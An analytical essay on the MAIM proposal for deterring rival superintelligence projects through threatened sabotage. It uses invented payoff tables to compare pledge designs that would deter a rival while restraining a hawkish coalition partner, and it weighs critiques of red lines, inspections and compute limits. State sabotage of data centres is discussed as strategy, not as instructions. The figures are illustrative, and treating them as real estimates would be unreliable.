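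The reasons for the low turnout are discouraging for a pact of middle powers. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies, and doubt about the future of those ties, had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. The Dutch defence minister said that governments did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries moved ahead. If these worries can deter states from signing a declaration with no legal force, they would deter them even more from joining an embargo on a superpower.

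None of these measures commits a state to help another that acts against a dangerous AI project, or that suffers retaliation for doing so. Existing defence treaties might still apply. If a NATO member sabotaged a foreign project and the state running it fired missiles at that member's territory, the strike could well count as an armed attack under Article 5, although each ally would choose its own response. The member could then call on its allies for help in a conflict that began with a decision they had no part in.

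## Deterring a rival's AI project while restraining a hawkish partner

Suppose several states agree that a rival must not build superintelligence on its own. One of them, the hawk, wants to sabotage the rival's data centres at the first sign of danger. Its partners would also act if they had to, but they fear retaliation and want better evidence first. The partners need a pledge that makes the rival expect joint action if it goes ahead, without letting the hawk count on their support if the hawk strikes too soon.

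In alliance theory's terms, the hawk is the ally, its partners are the defender and the rival is the adversary. The debate over MAIM, the regime of mutual sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed, has mostly concerned threats between the United States and China, so conclusions about a hawkish partner are inferences from alliance theory. Neither side of the MAIM debate has endorsed them.

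### Why uncertainty may not be enough

In the earlier example of a probabilistic pledge, any chance of intervention between 60% and 80% held back both the adversary and the ally. That range disappears if the adversary stands to gain much more. Suppose that each state gets 0 if nobody moves, and that the other payoffs, again invented, are these:

| | The partners join in | The partners stay out |
|---|---|---|
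| Rival, if it goes ahead with its project | Loses 40 | Gains 300 |
| Hawk, if it strikes early | Gains 20 | Loses 80 |

Let *p* be the chance of joint action. The rival's expected gain from going ahead is 300(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, or 300 − 340*p*, so it is deterred only if *p* is at least 300/340, about 0.88. The hawk's expected gain from striking early is 100*p* − 80, as in the original example, so it holds back only if *p* is at most 0.8. No value of *p* both deters the rival and restrains the hawk. At 0.85, the rival can expect to gain 11 by going ahead and the hawk can expect to gain 5 by striking.

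This result depends on how much the rival expects to gain. If success were worth 160 or less, an 80% chance of joint action would again hold back both. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique of the proposal, gives a reason to expect a higher figure, which is that leaders will run great risks to win if they believe the winner will dominate the world and the loser may be destroyed. Others doubt that the prize is so large. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that other states might steal the winning model or keep enough nuclear weapons to resist its owner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

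An 88% chance of joint action is a demanding standard. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates that if China expected American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, there is about a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months. This is one researcher's guess about a single state, and it is about delaying American AI, not stopping it. But a rival with these payoffs would go ahead if it put the chance of joint action at 60% or lower.

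### What a condition would require

Suppose instead that the coalition announces a line. It promises joint action if it judges that the rival has crossed the line, and says it won't help a partner that strikes before then. If its judgement is right 88% of the time, a rival that crosses faces an 88% chance of joint action, which is just enough to deter it. A hawk that strikes early gets help only if the coalition wrongly thinks the rival has crossed, a 12% chance that is far below the 80% at which striking becomes attractive.

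The coalition therefore needs to judge evidence accurately enough to deter the rival, since the hawk would hold back even if the coalition made many more mistakes. Treating doubtful evidence as proof can weaken deterrence, as in Schelling's example of a watchdog that bites innocent passers-by. The partners would sometimes attack a rival that had stayed behind the line, and a rival that expects to be attacked anyway has less reason to obey.

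If the rival also loses 40 from a mistaken attack, and the coalition is equally likely to err in either direction, the coalition needs to be right about 89.5% of the time. If it instead raises a false alarm in half of all innocent cases, it has to catch about 94% of real crossings.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe in *Against racing to AGI* how a government might wrongly believe that its opponent was training the world's most advanced AI in a particular data centre, perhaps because the opponent had begun to hide its work. The government might then fire missiles at the data centre and risk a nuclear war.

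The joint action must also succeed, and better wording of the pledge cannot ensure that. According to MIRI's critique, sabotage would probably only delay a project. Developers can restart training from an earlier saved copy, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the example, if joint action had a four-in-five chance of stopping the project, a rival certain that the coalition would act would still expect to gain 28 by going ahead.

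Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are more fragile than this. The largest data centres give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They also argue that threats can be useful even if they don't stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend resources protecting its project and might choose less dangerous methods.

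### Could the partners recognise a crossing?

Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation of AI without human help. MIRI objects that a coalition waiting for this would have little margin for error. The rival could move from permitted work, such as automated programming, to a decisive military advantage with very little warning. It could also approach the line in small steps, none of which clearly justified a strike. And a foreign government would have to judge the AIs' abilities from a distance, when even developers often cannot predict them.

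Wildeford and Delaney make similar objections. AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch, and a state might hide its work underground or spread it across many sites. It is also unclear how outsiders would learn more about that work. Under MAIM, states would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but MIRI points out that they would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

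Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable line, and that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not defined the exact threshold, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. A threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, but rivals could start with a rough line and clarify it through continuing talks. If the talks failed, early and limited sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

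This is a reasonable answer for one state facing one rival. It works less well for a coalition, because a vague line that makes the rival cautious also makes it easier for the hawkish partner to claim that the rival has crossed it. If early sabotage counts as communication, the hawk can present its own cyberattack as a warning on everyone's behalf. The other partners must then either endorse the warning, which lets the hawk decide where the line is, or disown it, which may suggest to the rival that they will tolerate its project.

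MIRI suggests moving the line back to something easier to observe, such as making advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centres. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) analyses such a regime, built on the MIRI draft's limit on training computation. The regime would rely on a few factories making almost all high-end AI chips and relatively few data centres holding most of the world's AI computing power.

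An earlier line would probably improve the coalition's accuracy, but it could weaken its resolve. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, and a large training run may look harmless to most voters. Barnett also allows that leaders might be unwilling to commit to using force, though he thinks that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably enforce the limit on others. Threats from a coalition whose members had accepted the limit would therefore be more believable than threats from one whose members were all still racing.

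A limit on computation would also need regular revision. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, the limit would have to fall to a ninth of its original level within two years to keep blocking the same kind of model. At each revision, the partners could disagree again about what counts as crossing the limit.

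### How much time would they have?

A coalition needs time to gather evidence, agree on what it shows and act. In its critique, MIRI warns that a recursion might move too fast for this. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. If that is right, partners could examine the evidence before deciding. If superintelligence followed within days or weeks, they would have to authorise action in advance or leave it to whichever member was ready first, probably the hawk.

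Delay also lowers the rival's chance of being stopped. Suppose the coalition recognises 95% of crossings but acts in time and succeeds in only 90% of those cases. The rival then has an 85.5% chance of being stopped, which is too low to deter it in the example. Acting after training has finished may be much harder. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and that nobody knows how to verify that every copy has been deleted.

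The urgency of deterring a rival's AI project depends on how quickly others could catch up. Delaney argues that a state has less reason to sabotage a rival's AI if it expects to match it soon afterwards, because the rival may never gain a decisive lead. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

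Barnett's figures suggest that AI methods could improve at very different rates over the next few years. A state that had a tenth of the leader's computing power and learned the same methods could reach the leader's present level in about seven months at the fastest rate, or about two years at the slowest, though the leader would have advanced further by then. The hawkish state could cite the slow estimate as a reason to strike now, while its partners could cite the fast one as a reason to wait.

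A reply posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article defends MAIM by arguing that a lag of a few months might amount to a large difference in ability once AI was speeding up its own development. Catching up also would not reassure states that mainly fear losing control of AI.

### Four ways to write the pledge

The devices in existing treaties and policies suggest four designs for the coalition. Each would send a different message to the rival and to the hawk:

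| Design | What the rival would infer | What the hawk would infer |
|---|---|---|
| Each partner must respond but chooses how | Every partner will do something, perhaps very little | It will get some help against retaliation, but perhaps not with a strike |
| Joint action only if the rival crosses a stated line | It is safe behind the line and in danger beyond it, if the partners can tell | It will be on its own if it strikes early, unless it can persuade the partners that the rival has crossed |
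| The partners refuse to say whether they will act | They may stay out, so a large enough prize is worth the gamble | They may join in once it has started |
| Certain sanctions for a crossing, with force left open | A crossing has a definite price and may also bring an attack | The partners will punish a crossing but may not support a strike |

Letting members choose their own responses would make the coalition easier to form, as it did for NATO. But the rival would have so much to gain that it would go ahead unless it expected the chosen responses to stop it. Discretion could also embolden the hawk. A cautious partner might send only air defences, as NATO members did for Turkey, but these would help a hawk that planned to strike first and then survive the retaliation. If air defences cut the hawk's loss from acting alone from 80 to 40, it would hold back only if the chance of joint action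 were no more than about 67%.

Making the pledge conditional on what triggers the conflict deters the rival and restrains the hawk, provided that the partners judge well and keep their word. They may find it hard to stay out once missiles are falling on the hawk's cities, the problem that American planners foresaw in Korea. The hawk might also act in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter a rival even if nobody knows who carried it out. That anonymity is a drawback for a coalition, because the partners cannot withhold help from a culprit they cannot identify, and the rival may retaliate against all of them. A hawk that expected to escape blame might gain by acting alone, and the threat of abandonment would then not restrain it.

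Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could suppress dangerous AI development elsewhere. A weaker rival would be easier to stop than a superpower, but it could do less to punish the hawkish partner, which would make that partner harder for its allies to restrain.

Deliberate uncertainty could slow a rival without stopping it. Delaney compares the situation to Russian flights near NATO airspace. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO member shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be more aggressive if it were sure that none would. However, an incursion offers Russia much less than superintelligence might offer the rival, so the same uncertainty may not be enough to restrain the rival.

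The rival and the hawk may also estimate the chance of joint action differently. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI power the way they count missiles, so governments are likely to disagree about who is ahead. They may then disagree about when the partners would feel threatened enough to act. If the rival put the chance of joint action at 70% and the hawk put it at 90%, the rival would expect to gain 62 by going ahead with its project, and the hawk would expect to gain 10 by striking.

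The fourth design adds a penalty that the partners are more likely to impose. Suppose the rival would lose 60 from sanctions whenever it crossed the line, whether or not it completed its project. A 71% chance of joint force would then be enough to deter it, and any chance from there up to 80% would restrain both the rival and the hawk. If completing the project cancelled that loss, the range would shrink to 75–80%. Unlike a missile strike, an embargo is also reversible if it turns out to be a mistake.

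This design fails if the rival expects a much larger prize. If success were worth 3,000, deterring the rival with the same sanctions would still require about a 97% chance of force. The design could also fail if partners that depended on trade with the rival refused to impose the sanctions. And the hawk might argue that sanctions would take years to hurt a project that could finish in months.

Combining the fourth design with a condition looks more promising than any of the four alone. The partners would rule out helping with any strike launched before the rival crossed the line. After a crossing, they would impose sanctions at once and decide separately whether to use force. With the original payoffs and sanctions that reduce the rival's payoff by 60, a coalition that recognised 90% of crossings would have to use force in about 80% of those it recognised. That proportion is still high, but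 it leaves room to hold back when the evidence is poor or retaliation would be disastrous.

### Reassuring the rival

If a rival is racing partly because it fears what others would do with superintelligence, the coalition could make its threats more effective by reducing that fear. If reassurance cut the value the rival places on success in the example from 300 to 120, a 75% chance of joint action would deter it. A chance between 75% and 80% would then restrain both the rival and the hawk, and no one would need to judge whether the rival had crossed a line.

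*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues for reassurance in a slightly different setting. It considers how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which would give them less reason to attack it first. Applying this argument to a coalition that wants a rival to stop racing is a further inference.

Hendrycks and Khoja are sceptical of such assurances. In their example, an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Patell and Guest object that this ignores ways to build trust, but they accept two serious obstacles. A state that becomes overwhelmingly powerful may no longer care about the penalties for breaking its word. Its aims may also change, because new leaders take office or power changes the current ones.

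Some familiar signals, such as spending money to show good faith, would therefore prove little, because an aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an attack while it finishes its project. Patell and Guest see more promise in placing assets in escrow, which a state would forfeit if it broke its promise. Governments could also add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the rules that AI systems are trained to follow, but outsiders would find that hard to verify, and developers cannot yet make AI systems obey such rules reliably.

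Even partial reassurance may help. An adversary may doubt that superintelligence would allow anyone to dominate the world, that the United States will build it first, or that the United States would use it for conquest. Patell and Guest argue that, given such doubts, a modest increase in the adversary's confidence could keep it from starting a preventive war. The same may be true of a rival deciding whether to race.

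A coalition would have to convince the rival that it would be safe if it stayed behind the line, and that the partners would not use the pause to build superintelligence themselves. Delaney thinks that China would probably provoke American escalation if it sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, and that the United States would be more willing to slow down if China did too. By the same logic, the partners should deny help to any member that crosses the line, including the hawkish partner. If that partner struck early, the rival would learn that staying behind the line had not protected it, and would no longer be reassured.

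Some measures that reduce the danger between rivals could make the hawkish partner bolder. Delaney suggests that governments that want a stable MAIM regime build data centres in remote places, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to lead to war. But a hawkish partner that expected milder retaliation would have less to fear from striking alone.

Inspections look better on both counts, because they would give the partners better evidence that the rival had crossed the line and let an innocent rival answer the hawkish partner's accusations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard verification and international cooperation as essential, partly because they expect deterrence to be temporary. As methods and chips improve, dangerous projects will depend less on large data centres that others can find and attack.
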